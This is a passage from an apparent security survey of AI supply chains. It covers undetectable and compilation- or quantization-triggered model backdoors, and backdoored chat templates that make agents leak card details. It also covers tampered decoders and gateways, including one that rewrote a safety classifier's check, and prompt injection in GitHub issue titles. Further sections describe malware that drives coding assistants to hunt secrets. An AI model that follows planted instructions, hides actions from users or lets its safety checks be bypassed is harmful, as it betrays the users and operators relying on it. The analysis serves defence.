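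Someone who can inspect the model's internals might notice the signature test. The paper's second result addresses this, but only for simpler models. One type, which uses random Fourier features, passes the input through many randomly chosen wave functions and learns how much weight to give each. The attacker trains the model honestly on the real data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling these numbers from ordinary ones would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. If they are right, no efficient test can detect the backdoor noticeably better than chance, even with all the model's weights and training data. The paper has a similar result for networks with a single hidden layer of random units, under a different assumption.

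Clifford and colleagues correctly summarise this work as showing backdoors that are infeasible to detect from outside or inside, but the result about detection from inside applies only to these simple models. It does not show that a backdoor in a large language model would be undetectable to someone holding the weights. The theorem also does not show that attackers will use such a construction in practice, or that a defender who cannot detect a backdoor cannot remove it. It covers only inspection of the model. The routine in the training software that drew the random numbers would still contain the attacker's change, and a careful reader could find it there.

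If the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can find every possible backdoor in every model.

### Backdoors from a tampered compiler

An attacker can also add a backdoor after training, through the compiler. Clifford and colleagues altered TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models, so that it added a small branch to each model it compiled. The branch checks the input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer. As with Thompson's compiler backdoor, the source, which here is the original model, contains no sign of the attack.

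The trigger is a pattern of repetition. In text, it can be the spacing between uses of the word "and". With seven uses and spacings of up to nine tokens, there are 9⁷ possible patterns, or nearly five million, and the one the researchers chose does not occur in Wikipedia. In an image, the trigger consists of tiny colour changes in a patch ten pixels square. Each pixel has three colour values that either match a reference value or do not, which gives 2³⁰⁰ patterns, far too many to search. The backdoor worked every time in the experiments and did not affect ordinary inputs. One tampered model, which was supposed to flag harmful text, failed to do so when the trigger was present.

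Checks on the data and the original model miss this backdoor because the compiler adds it later. Retraining the original model does not help if the owner then compiles it with the same compiler, which adds the backdoor again. Most backdoor detectors look for traces in the weights, which the compiler never changes. Testing the compiled model on ordinary inputs also misses the backdoor, because the trigger is too rare to turn up by accident.

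The compiled model contains the extra code. In one text model, Clifford and colleagues found about 600 additional lines in a 12,000-line function, and three added functions had names that hinted at their purpose. But an attacker who distributed the compiled model could remove those names. The researchers judged that someone who already knew the attack could find the backdoor this way, but that finding it would otherwise be intractable.

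One suggested way to detect the attack is to run each input twice, once with a little random noise added. The noise would destroy the trigger, so the two answers would differ. This doubles the computing needed, and a better trigger might survive the noise. Reading the compiler's source line by line would reveal the attack if the malicious code were in the source, but automated scanners would probably miss it because it contains no conventional programming error.

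As evidence that attackers can reach such software, Clifford and colleagues cite the 2022 compromise of PyTorch through a fake torchtriton package. PyTorch uses the genuine package when compiling models, so the attacker was well placed to tamper with them. The malware collected files and other information from people's machines, but no one has reported that it altered their models.

### Backdoors that need no tampering with the compiler

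ImpNet requires the attacker to alter the compiler. The more recent *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. It used official, unmodified compilers and produced models that gained a working backdoor only when compiled.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Compilers rearrange calculations to make models faster, which changes the results slightly, by less than a millionth in these experiments. These changes don't normally affect the model's answer. Chen and colleagues exploited them by adjusting an activation function, a part of a neural network that passes on some values and suppresses others. An input with the trigger then produced a value just below the function's threshold before compilation and just above it afterwards. They trained the later layers to give the attacker's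 answer only when the value was passed on.

The researchers tested six image models with three compilers on two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four leading backdoor detectors gave the models scores like those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked between 96% and 100% of the time. The detectors missed the backdoor because the models they examined did not yet respond to the trigger. The researchers could also target a single combination of compiler and processor. One backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor but stayed at chance level in the other five combinations. The method also worked on two small language models.

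The same paper reports natural triggers, which nobody had planted, in 31 of 100 popular image models. The researchers searched for inputs on which a model was almost undecided between two answers, so that the tiny change from compilation could switch its answer. The resulting triggers were large. This is stronger evidence that compiled models are not exact copies of the originals than that an attacker could do much with the models people already use.

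*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to seven language models with one to eight billion parameters. The backdoor activates only when the text contains a trigger and the model is run in an optimised way. The attacker changes only the weights. In the model's later layers, the attack enlarges the small numerical difference between standard and optimised running until it can change the answer. The training uses four losses, one for each combination of triggered or clean text and standard or optimised running. Only the loss for triggered text and optimised running rewards the attacker's answer.

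The backdoors worked more often when the optimisation changed the model's numbers more. The success rate averaged 95% with quantization, in this case storing numbers in eight bits, and 85% with PyTorch's compiler. It averaged 62% with CUDA Graphs, which mostly changes how work reaches the graphics processor. Backdoors built for PyTorch's compiler worked 55% of the time in vLLM, which may be enough for an attacker. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap in testing: people evaluate a model at full precision, then deploy a quantized version that behaves differently.

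Wang and colleagues' percentages can mislead because all four of their tasks had only two possible answers. One unmodified model already gave the attacker's preferred answer to every triggered medical question. A better measure is the difference in results between the two ways of running the model, and by that measure the attack was usually strong but sometimes weak. In one case, the model gave the attacker's answer to 45% of triggered questions even when run the standard way, although an auditor would have had to know the trigger to notice.

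Fine-tuning on a small set of trusted examples cut the attack success rate to 2% or less in Wang and colleagues' main tests. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the rate after fine-tuning was still between 5% and 24%, well above that of clean models. Fine-tuning therefore seems worth doing, but it does not guarantee a clean model. Testing the model in the form people will use is a more direct precaution, although an ordinary test would probably still miss a rare trigger.

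### Does a hash settle it?

Supporters of the ordinary-security view have a good reply to much of this, which is that an altered library is still an altered file. If a team checks the hash of its training library or compiler against the hash of a known good copy before using it, the check exposes both blind backdoors and ImpNet. This is much easier than searching a model for a backdoor, and the undetectability theorem does not rule it out.

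The reply works only if somebody makes the comparison in time. Suppose a team trains a model in March with a tampered library and installs a clean version in April. In May every file on the team's machines matches its published hash, but the model still has the backdoor. If the team had kept a signed provenance record of the exact files used in each training run, it could identify which models to distrust once it learned of the bad library. Someone who downloads only the finished weights can't check those files and depends on the publisher having kept a record.

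Training differs most from ordinary software in how hard a compromise can be to repair. XcodeGhost also left its effects in the apps it built, but developers could rebuild those apps cheaply with a clean copy of Xcode. Similarly, the owner of a model with a compiler backdoor can recompile the original model with a clean compiler. But a team whose training library was compromised may have to repeat the whole training run, which can be very expensive. Comparing the old and new weights may not confirm the tampering either, because small differences in the order of calculations can make two untampered runs produce different weights.

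In other cases there is no good copy to compare with:

| Case | What a hash of the software shows | What might help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copy of a clean library or compiler, checked before use | The tampering | Nothing more needed |
| Same, but replaced before anyone checked | Nothing wrong | A record of the files used for each model |
| Malicious change accepted into an official release | Nothing wrong | Review of the source code |
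| Malicious code from the model's own publisher | Nothing wrong | Refusing to run the publisher's code |
| Weights designed to exploit a clean compiler | Nothing wrong | Testing the deployed form; fine-tuning |

An official release can itself contain malicious code, as XZ Utils did. In ImpNet's third scenario, the attacker offers a compiler project support for a new processor and hides the backdoor in the contribution. In Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker publishes the model, so checking the hash would only confirm that the victim received the malicious code intact. Their most direct advice is that code bundled with a model should not run by default, which would make many popular models unusable for now.

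In the attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the compiler is unmodified, so it would correctly pass a hash check. Strictly speaking, these attacks put backdoors in published weights and don't compromise any software. They matter here because they undermine the common assumption that, if all the files are genuine, the model someone runs is the same as the model someone tested.

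## The case for a new problem in the software that runs models

An attacker can also change what an AI system does by tampering with the programs that prepare the model's input and handle its output. No test of the weights will detect this, because the attacker hasn't changed them.

People who think AI creates a new security problem rely on this as well as on the training and compiler attacks. The usual reply is that an altered file has an altered hash. That reply works better at some stages of a request than at others, so it helps to follow a request from the tokenizer to the gateway.

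### Tokenizers

A tokenizer uses a table that pairs fragments of text with numbers. Suppose the words "allow" and "deny" are each a single token, and an attacker swaps their numbers. A user asks for a firewall rule to deny outside connections, and the model receives a request to allow them. If the same altered table turns the answer back into text, the two swaps partly cancel out, and the user gets a muddled reply. A more effective attack would change only the output table. When the model wrote "deny", the user or the program that carries out tool calls would get "allow".

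Users would soon notice if two common words were swapped in the table that maps text to numbers, but they might never notice a swap that affected a fragment of a single web address or package name. A simple test is to convert some text to numbers and back and check whether it has changed. This exposes a change made in only one direction, if the test text includes the affected word, but not a swap made in both. Comparing the whole table with the publisher's copy exposes both kinds of change.

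### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that formats a conversation for the model. Because it can contain conditions, it can insert an extra instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The user never sees this instruction, and the model receives it in the position reserved for the system's operator, whose instructions models learn to prioritize.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured how well a backdoor in the chat template works. They used GGUF files, which pack a model's weights, tokenizer settings and template together. Model companies usually release only the full-size weights, and volunteers make most of the smaller GGUF versions that people run on their own machines. The attacker downloads one of these, replaces the template and uploads the result under a plausible name.

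The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with a clean template and an altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase. In one test the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. In another, a request for references made the model include a link to the attacker's site.

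| Attacker's aim | Result without the backdoor | Result when triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to factual questions | 90% correct | 15% correct |
| A visible link | 0% of answers | 90% |
| A link hidden in the answer's formatting code | 0% | 81% |
| A link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

When the trigger phrase was absent, the altered template gave the model exactly the same input as the clean one, so ordinary testing would find nothing. The wrong answers were also fluent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, the clean system correctly answered the priesthood, and the tampered one answered medicine. The attack worked about equally well in four different inference programs because each runs the template before the model.

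Wrong answers do harm only if somebody believes them, so the researchers also tested agents. One agent had to buy two items from a mock online shop, and the trigger was the card details form appearing. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. In the other demonstration, a developer asked a coding agent to make a web app "production ready". The agent did so, but it also added a line that loaded the attacker's code in the browser of anyone who used the app, and it didn't mention that line in its summary of the changes.

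Larger tests gave less uniform results. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 61% with an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. A template can only add text, which the model must then act on. In most of the runs where the instruction failed with Qwen3-8B, the model either focused on the user's task while reasoning or ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning.

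Existing defences against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages or documents, did little to stop the attack because they screen material that arrives from outside, and the template's instruction is already in place. One defence cut the attack's success rate against the Mistral model from 83% to 36% on a second benchmark, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

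These percentages apply only when the trigger appears, and in most of the tests the researchers inserted it themselves. In real use, the damage would depend on how often people happened to write the phrase. An attacker could choose a common phrase, but then more people might notice something odd.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded a file with a backdoored template to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, and the template contained neither. An earlier flaw had let a malicious template run any code on the user's machine, and developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. That restriction does not stop this backdoor, which uses only the ordinary text handling that every template needs. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes an app for running models, but neither had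 committed to a remedy when the paper appeared.

Hashes are less useful than usual here, because there is no official hash to compare with if the model's maker never released a GGUF version. But the template is readable text, so anyone can extract it and compare it with the official one, and the researchers released a tool that does this. The comparison would flag their attack along with many harmless edits, since organisations often add their own instructions to templates. In April 2026 the GGUF files on Hugging Face contained 3,130 different templates, so somebody has to judge which differences matter. That is still far easier than searching weights for a backdoor, so this case fits the ordinary-security view fairly well.

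### Decoders

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The decoder turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. A token's probability is e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of e raised to the power of each token's score.

Imagine that a user asks whether an email attachment is safe to open and that the model is choosing between just two tokens:

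```
                    "No"              "Yes"
Clean decoder       score 2 → 0.88    score 0 → 0.12
Tampered decoder    score 2 → 0.12    score 4 → 0.88
```

With the clean decoder, e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is 1, so the probability of "No" is 7.4 ÷ 8.4, or 0.88. The tampered decoder adds 4 to the score for "Yes". The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so they swap when the gap changes from 2 in favour of "No" to 2 in favour of "Yes".

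This one change can affect the whole answer because a model produces each token based on the ones before it. After "Yes", it will often explain why the attachment is safe. The explanation comes from the genuine model and has its usual style. Unlike a template, a decoder also doesn't need the model to follow an instruction, because a large enough addition always makes the decoder choose the attacker's token.

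A decoder that favoured "Yes" in every conversation would soon look broken, but one that did so only for questions about a particular company might go unnoticed. Chance in normal decoding helps to hide the tampering. Even the clean decoder says "Yes" about one time in eight, so a single surprising answer doesn't prove tampering. Someone could ask this exact question 20 times and expect about 18 "No" answers from a clean decoder and two or three from the tampered one, but they would have to know which question to ask. Reading the code might not quickly reveal the tampering either, because many inference programs include a legitimate setting that adjusts scores, for instance to stop a model using a certain word.

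### Safety filters

A safety filter is a separate program or model that checks what goes into or comes out of the main model and blocks anything that breaks the rules. An attacker could disable one by changing a single number, the threshold at which it blocks. Users complain when a filter blocks too much, but most won't notice if it stops blocking altogether, because most requests are harmless anyway.

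In coding tools, filters also decide which commands may run. Claude Code has an auto mode in which a safety classifier, instead of the developer, approves each tool call. According to LiteLLM, Anthropic began moving this classifier from the client to its own servers on 18 September 2026. The change required gateways to handle requests in a way that LiteLLM and some others did not, and LiteLLM first released a fix four days later. The incident involved no tampering, but it showed that the safety check had come to depend on software its designers did not control.

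Attackers can also get in through a filter. LiteLLM lets administrators write custom Python filters that run on the gateway. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how code in such a filter could escape its restrictions and take over the server. LiteLLM replaced the restrictions with stronger ones in April 2026. In September, *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reported another flaw in the same feature that gave a logged-in attacker full control of the machine.

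### Gateways

Because a gateway sees the conversation unencrypted, whoever controls it can rewrite the client's request, including the system instructions. An attacker could delete a prohibition or add a preference for some product, and the request would still look normal to the provider. The user would see only that the assistant behaved a little differently.

Gateways can damage instructions even by accident. Claude Code puts a short identifying note at the start of its system instructions, and Anthropic's servers remove the note before the model runs. Anthropic warns gateway operators that if they merge this note with the text that follows, the servers will discard the rest of the system instructions along with it.

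A gateway can alter a model's answer on its way back to the user, perhaps by changing a figure or a link, or replace the answer with a tool call. Obsidian's researchers demonstrated the second attack on Claude Code in auto mode, connected through a LiteLLM server they had taken over. They used callbacks, a LiteLLM feature that lets the operator run extra code on every request and reply. The developer typed only "hello", and the callback replaced the model's reply with a command. Claude Code sent the command to its safety classifier, but that request went through the same gateway, and the callback rewrote it to make the command look permitted. Claude Code then ran the command, which gave the researchers control of the developer's machine. The callback removed the command from the conversation before the next request reached the model.

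An altered tool call doesn't have to persuade a reader, as altered prose does. It also faces fewer obstacles than a hidden instruction in a template or web page, which has to influence the model and sometimes fails. The altered call only has to pass the client's permission check, which many developers skip. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A false sentence can also be corrected later, but by then a command may have deleted files or sent off a password.

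Running the classifier on Anthropic's servers should remove the separate safety question that Obsidian's callback rewrote. But a gateway could still replace a tool call after the server approved it, unless the client could confirm that the approval was for that exact call. Claude Code avoids the problem when it checks whether a web address is safe to visit, because it contacts Anthropic directly instead of through the gateway.

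Obsidian Security's researchers took over the server by combining several flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator. LiteLLM had fixed these flaws by 25 April 2026. But an attacker with an administrator's key can hijack even a fully patched gateway, because LiteLLM lets administrators register tools that run as programs on the server. Obsidian used this to run code on a later version, 1.88.0, and describes it as a trade-off rather than a bug. Such a key is sometimes easy to get. Shriki scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default administrator's key or required no login. Attackers don't need a key if they tamper with the LiteLLM package itself, as some did in March and October 2026.

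All these ways in are familiar, and so are the ordinary-security view's remedies: installing updates, changing default keys and checking the files on the server. Checking the files matters because LiteLLM's administration screens don't show callbacks, so an operator has to look for them in the configuration file and the installed code. The developers who use the gateway usually can't do that, so they depend on the operator. If the operator misses the change, the developers can look for signs of it only in the gateway's replies.

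### A fault that showed up only on the bill

An accident in July 2026 gives some idea of how much people can learn from those replies. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how LiteLLM, where all three authors work, rearranged its customers' system messages for several days while the answers stayed correct.

In May, Claude Code began inserting system messages partway through a conversation as well as at the start. Older Claude models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, rejected requests that contained these mid-conversation messages. A customer wrote a patch that moved every system message to the start, and LiteLLM included it in a release on 4 July.

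The patch stopped the errors but interfered with caching. A provider saves its work on the earlier part of a conversation to avoid repeating it every turn. It can reuse that work only up to the point where the new request first differs from an earlier one. Whenever LiteLLM moved a new system message to the top, the conversation below it no longer matched, and the provider had to process it all again. This happened about every three turns, and the extra cost soon added up, because text from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price, while saving new text costs 1.25 or 2 times the normal price.

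For the customers who reported the problem, the share of text that came from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. One customer noticed on 6 July and sent a detailed report on 8 July, and LiteLLM released a fix on 10 July. The company had tested the patch only on single-message exchanges, which could not reveal the fault. Neither the human reviewer nor the AI review tools had flagged a problem.

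Other LiteLLM faults were easier to notice because requests failed. LiteLLM records three in February 2026 that lasted about three hours each. Another that month broke connections to providers and took longer to fix, about six days.

The July fault is evidence that an answer can be correct even when the gateway has altered the request. It is weaker evidence of how long an attack would last, because nobody was trying to hide the change and there were no wrong answers to notice. An attacker could also avoid the symptom that exposed the fault. A hidden instruction that stayed the same in every request would be cached with everything else, and changing only the reply would hardly affect the cache. Wang and colleagues at LiteLLM have since added a weekly test that compares cache use, delays, errors and spending with normal levels. It should catch a similar accident, but it does not check whether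 the gateway has changed the meaning of an answer.

### Comparing and signing answers

Supporters of the ordinary-security view can reply that users could check for tampering by sending the same questions to a trusted copy of the system and comparing the answers. Providers could also sign their responses so that clients could detect any change.

Comparing answers works well for a model on the user's own machine. A clean copy of the inference software, with the same weights and random sampling turned off, should normally give the same answers, apart from small differences in rounding. For a hosted model, the closest equivalent is to send some requests directly to the provider and compare the answers with those from the gateway. Rare triggers are the main obstacle in both cases. If a backdoor responds to one request in 10,000, a tester who sends 1,000 typical requests has about a 90% chance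 of seeing nothing wrong. Comparing the files themselves, where possible, doesn't require guessing the trigger.

A gateway could not alter a signed tool call without invalidating the signature. Because the client would check every response, signatures would catch even tampering that happens only when a trigger appears. But they would protect responses only between the provider and the client. If someone had tampered with the provider's own tokenizer or decoder, the provider would sign the tampered answer. Signing would also interfere with gateways like LiteLLM that translate responses from one provider's format into another's, because any translation changes the text.

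Xie and colleagues say that providers must choose to offer signed responses, and they designed their own defence on the assumption that clients cannot count on them. Some providers do run a related check on data that clients send back. Claude models can return a record of their reasoning, which the client sends back on the next turn. Anthropic says its servers can reject this record if the system instructions, tools or earlier messages differ from those in the request that produced it. OpenAI similarly encrypts some reasoning records and ties them to the customer's organisation. LiteLLM discovered this when follow-up requests it sent through a different organisation's account failed.

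These checks are much weaker than a signature that the client can verify. Anthropic's servers compare only what they receive, so a gateway that makes the same change on every turn should pass. When the check fails, Claude Code removes the earlier reasoning records, tries again and leaves them out from then on. That keeps the conversation going after a harmless mismatch, but the developer may never learn of a suspicious one.

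Another approach is to prevent the gateway's operator from reading or changing the conversation. Xie and colleagues built a gateway that handles the text inside a hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The enclave produces a signed statement of exactly which code it is running, and the client checks this statement before sending anything. In their tests, the gateway blocked every kind of rewriting they tried, including rewriting that depended on a trigger, and added about six milliseconds to each request. The gateway still reveals the length and timing of messages, and its protection depends on the hardware being sound.

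A few companies already sell or publish gateways based on enclaves. Xie and colleagues object that clients can check these gateways only after sending their text, and that the protected code is harder to review because it does more than pass messages along. An enclave's signed statement identifies the code but does not show that it is safe, so somebody still has to read it. Xie and colleagues' own protected code is 851 lines long. When they planted ten faults in it, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

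## The case that client applications are the weak point

Signing a model's answers, or hiding them from whoever runs the gateway, protects them only until they reach the user's machine. The AI client on that machine shows the answers, carries out tool calls and follows settings stored in ordinary text files. Several security companies think this makes the client the weakest part of an AI system. Most of them sell products that monitor developers' machines, so they benefit from that conclusion, but they have also published the most detailed accounts of the attacks.

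A coding assistant usually runs with the permissions of the user who started it, so it can read that user's files, use the keys stored there and run commands. Other programs the user runs usually have the same permissions, so they can edit the assistant's settings. A malicious package can therefore make changes to the assistant that remain after the user deletes the package.

### What an attacker can alter on disk

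The most direct target is the client program. Cursor, VS Code and related editors consist largely of JavaScript that runs from text files, so an attacker can alter the editors without special tools. Extensions add more code, and in *Deep Dive* Goldberg built a malicious one for Cursor to show that such code can reach all the user's files, replace other extensions and survive a restart.

The remaining targets are settings. Instruction files hold standing guidance for the model, such as a project's coding style. Hooks are commands that the client runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session, and developers use them to prepare a project's tools. The client also stores the address to which it sends requests and a list of tool servers, which are programs that supply the model with tools.

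| What the attacker alters | What the change can do | Does the maker's signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Program files | Run the attacker's code whenever the client starts | Yes, if something checks it after the change |
| Extensions | Run code inside the client | Sometimes, but a malicious official release passes |
| Instruction files | Add orders that the model reads in every conversation | No |
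| Session-start commands | Run a program each time the user starts work | No |
| List of tool servers | Offer the model the attacker's tools, or intercept traffic to real ones | No |
| Address for requests | Send whole conversations through the attacker's server | No |

A software maker can sign only what it ships, so its signature can't cover settings that users need to change. Even on program files, a signature helps only if something checks it again after installation. VS Code compares some of its files with expected fingerprints and warns the user when they differ, but Goldberg points out that the fingerprints are stored in another file on the same machine, which an attacker can also edit.

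Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) makes the strongest claim for treating these settings as a special danger. According to Tenable, there is no other kind of file that developers trust, software acts on automatically, and the model treats as instructions. This is slightly oversimplified, because hooks and instruction files are mostly separate. The client runs a hook without involving the model, whereas an instruction file has no effect unless the model follows it. Only the instruction file is really new, since programs have run commands from start-up files for decades.

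Attackers can also use the list of tool servers to steal logins. *Tamper-detection for Claude Code*, the web page of a small tool that watches Claude Code's settings files, describes an attack that the security company Mitiga reported in 2026. A malicious npm package rewrote the settings so that traffic to the user's tool servers passed through the attacker's machine, which captured login tokens. According to the page, the report was out of scope, so the vendor will not issue a fix. That decision would be reasonable if a program that can edit the user's files can already do whatever the attacker wants, and much of the disagreement about clients is over whether it can.

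### Cursor and Amazon Q

The first main case involved program files. In May 2025, *Backdooring the IDE* (Boychenko, 2025) described three npm packages that offered "the cheapest Cursor API", apparently to attract developers who wanted to pay less for Cursor's AI models. The packages sent the user's Cursor login to the attacker, then downloaded more code and used it to overwrite a file inside the Mac version of Cursor. The new code ran with the user's permissions the next time the editor started. One package also turned off automatic updates, which might otherwise have replaced the altered file.

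According to The Hacker News (2025), one of the three packages, aiide-cur, went online on 14 February, and all three were still available in May. Developers had downloaded them more than 3,200 times, although some downloads may not have altered an editor. Because the packages modified Cursor itself, Boychenko advised victims to restore it from a verified installer.

The cost of using AI models made the bait attractive, but the method would work on any editor built the same way. The attacker could also have changed the model's suggestions from inside the editor. Boychenko describes stolen logins and a way to run further code, and warns that the attacker could then copy a victim's source code or add malicious dependencies to it.

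In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, and so did not have to trick anyone into installing it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the breach to an overly permissive access token in the project's build system. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

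The added code called Amazon's command-line assistant with a prompt to produce commands that would wipe the user's machine and cloud resources, according to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025). A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025) reports nearly one million installs of the extension, but that figure covers every version.

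Here the attacker wanted the assistant itself to do the damage. An ordinary script can delete files more dependably, because it doesn't rely on a model following instructions. But the prompt was more flexible, because it could leave the assistant to work out which cloud resources a particular victim had and how to delete them. The code never ran, so nobody knows how often the assistant would have followed the prompt.

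### Assistants that searched for secrets

In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that they put commands in the title of a proposed change, and an automated check ran the commands by mistake. This let them steal the token for publishing to npm. Their malicious versions of Nx stayed online for four hours on 26 August.

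When someone installed a compromised version of Nx, a malicious script collected credentials directly and then looked for three command-line AI assistants: Claude Code, Gemini and Amazon Q. Without altering the assistants' files, the script started any it found with permission prompts switched off and asked them to list files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded the results to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

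Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how well this worked, using leaked data from more than a thousand cases. About half the victims had at least one of the assistants. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Almost a quarter of the requests to Gemini failed because by default it could read only the current project's folder. Some copies of Claude Code had no credit left, or needed the user to approve the option that skips permission prompts. In many other cases, the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files.

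Overall, the assistants helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way. Ordinary code stole most of the more than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the attack's first phase. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, which did not require an assistant either.

The attackers rewrote their prompt twice during those few hours. One version told the model that it was doing authorised penetration testing (looking for security holes with the owner's permission), and Wiz linked that phrase to refusals. A better prompt or a more compliant model might have found more, so the low success rate may not hold for later attacks. Still, it shows that a client's default restrictions can hinder an attacker even when the malware already has the user's permissions.

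### Cline and SANDWORM_MODE

The attacker of the coding assistant Cline got in through an AI system that belonged to its developers, not its users. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, its title was inserted directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that instructions in a title could make Claude install an attacker's package. Claude did so in every test on a copy of the repository. An attacker could then tamper with a cache that the release pipeline also used, and steal the tokens for publishing Cline. Attackers later used the same kind of shared cache against TanStack.

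Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after Khan published the details on 9 February, removing the bug-sorting system within half an hour. But when it replaced its tokens, it deleted the wrong npm token. Khan passed on an anonymous tip that the old credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February somebody used the npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

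Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compared Cline CLI 2.3.0 with the previous version and found that the program was identical and the only addition was an install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The release was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline describes the payload as harmless. That seems right about the code, but the script installed an agent that can run commands, and users had not agreed to it. The damage could have been far worse, because until 9 February the exposed tokens could also have been used to publish Cline's editor extension, which had passed five million installs.

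The SANDWORM_MODE worm, which Socket described the same month, did change AI clients. It came in 19 npm packages published under two names. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports that it placed a tool server in a hidden folder and added that server to the settings of Claude Desktop and the code editors Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf. The server's instructions told the assistant to read keys and passwords without mentioning it and to pass them on through the server's tools. The client treated the server as a tool the user had chosen to install.

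The worm stole some passwords and cryptocurrency keys at once, but on developers' machines it waited two to four days before doing the rest. By then a security team might no longer have the records that linked the theft to the package. The worm also changed the settings of Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, so that every new project on the machine would carry the infection. It also stole access keys for nine model providers. CrowdStrike describes a feature that destroys the user's files if the worm can neither spread nor send anything out, though SecurityWeek reports that it was inactive.

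The rogue tool server gave the worm a second way to collect secrets that its own code was already stealing. AI tools may have helped the worm more by making its activity harder to spot. Coding assistants routinely run commands, edit settings and start other programs for legitimate reasons, and automated release systems routinely publish packages, so much of what the worm did looked like normal work. CrowdStrike looked for ways to detect 14 of the worm's behaviours and found some signal for nine, but only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers.

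### Mini Shai-Hulud

Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm behind the TanStack and Mistral incidents of May 2026, combined theft, self-copying and changes to AI clients on a larger scale. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) cites Socket's finding that the campaign had been active since 29 April and had already hit packages related to the business software company SAP. Socket suspects the group TeamPCP of running it. Corgea (2026) attributes several earlier attacks to the same group, including the one on the scanner Trivy that exposed litellm's publishing token.

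The worm republished infected versions of its victims' packages. It also wrote files into source repositories its victims could edit, and those files could infect colleagues who had never installed a bad package.

Corgea counted 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages in the wave that began on 11 May, plus several Python packages. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports more than 400 packages, but it may be counting versions, because Armor reports about 170 packages and more than 400 versions. According to Armor, another wave on 19 May hit 317 packages in 22 minutes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the packages in the first wave had 518 million total downloads, which again measures their popularity. It also reports that the attack created at least 400 repositories of stolen credentials. This is closer to a count of victims, but still rough, since the worm also sent credentials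 out by other routes.

The worm infected several AI packages: Mistral's client libraries for Python and JavaScript; guardrails-ai, a library that checks a model's inputs and outputs against rules; and @squawk/mcp, a tool-server package. Earlier in the campaign it had infected PyTorch Lightning, which many people use to organise model training. Tenable's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) lists OpenAI and Mistral among the companies breached. Accounts of the May wave describe malware that stole credentials, although attackers could also have used a safety library like guardrails-ai to weaken safety checks.

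The worm's changes to AI assistants came in two forms. The first put settings files into repositories, and Crosley, drawing on reports by several security companies, finds that it was already used in the attack on SAP-related packages. One file contained a hook, an instruction that made Claude Code run the malware at the start of each session. In the sequence described in Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents*, a developer copies the repository and opens it in Claude Code, and the hook downloads a JavaScript runtime, which starts the malware. The malware then checks more than 130 places where credential files might be and sends what it finds to a server posing as a performance-data service, while nothing appears on the developer's screen.

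Some clients ask users whether they trust a folder before running anything in it. This helps less with a colleague's project, which users have good reason to trust, than with a stranger's. In older versions of Amazon Q, once the user had agreed to trust a folder, commands in a malicious project's settings could run automatically, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026).

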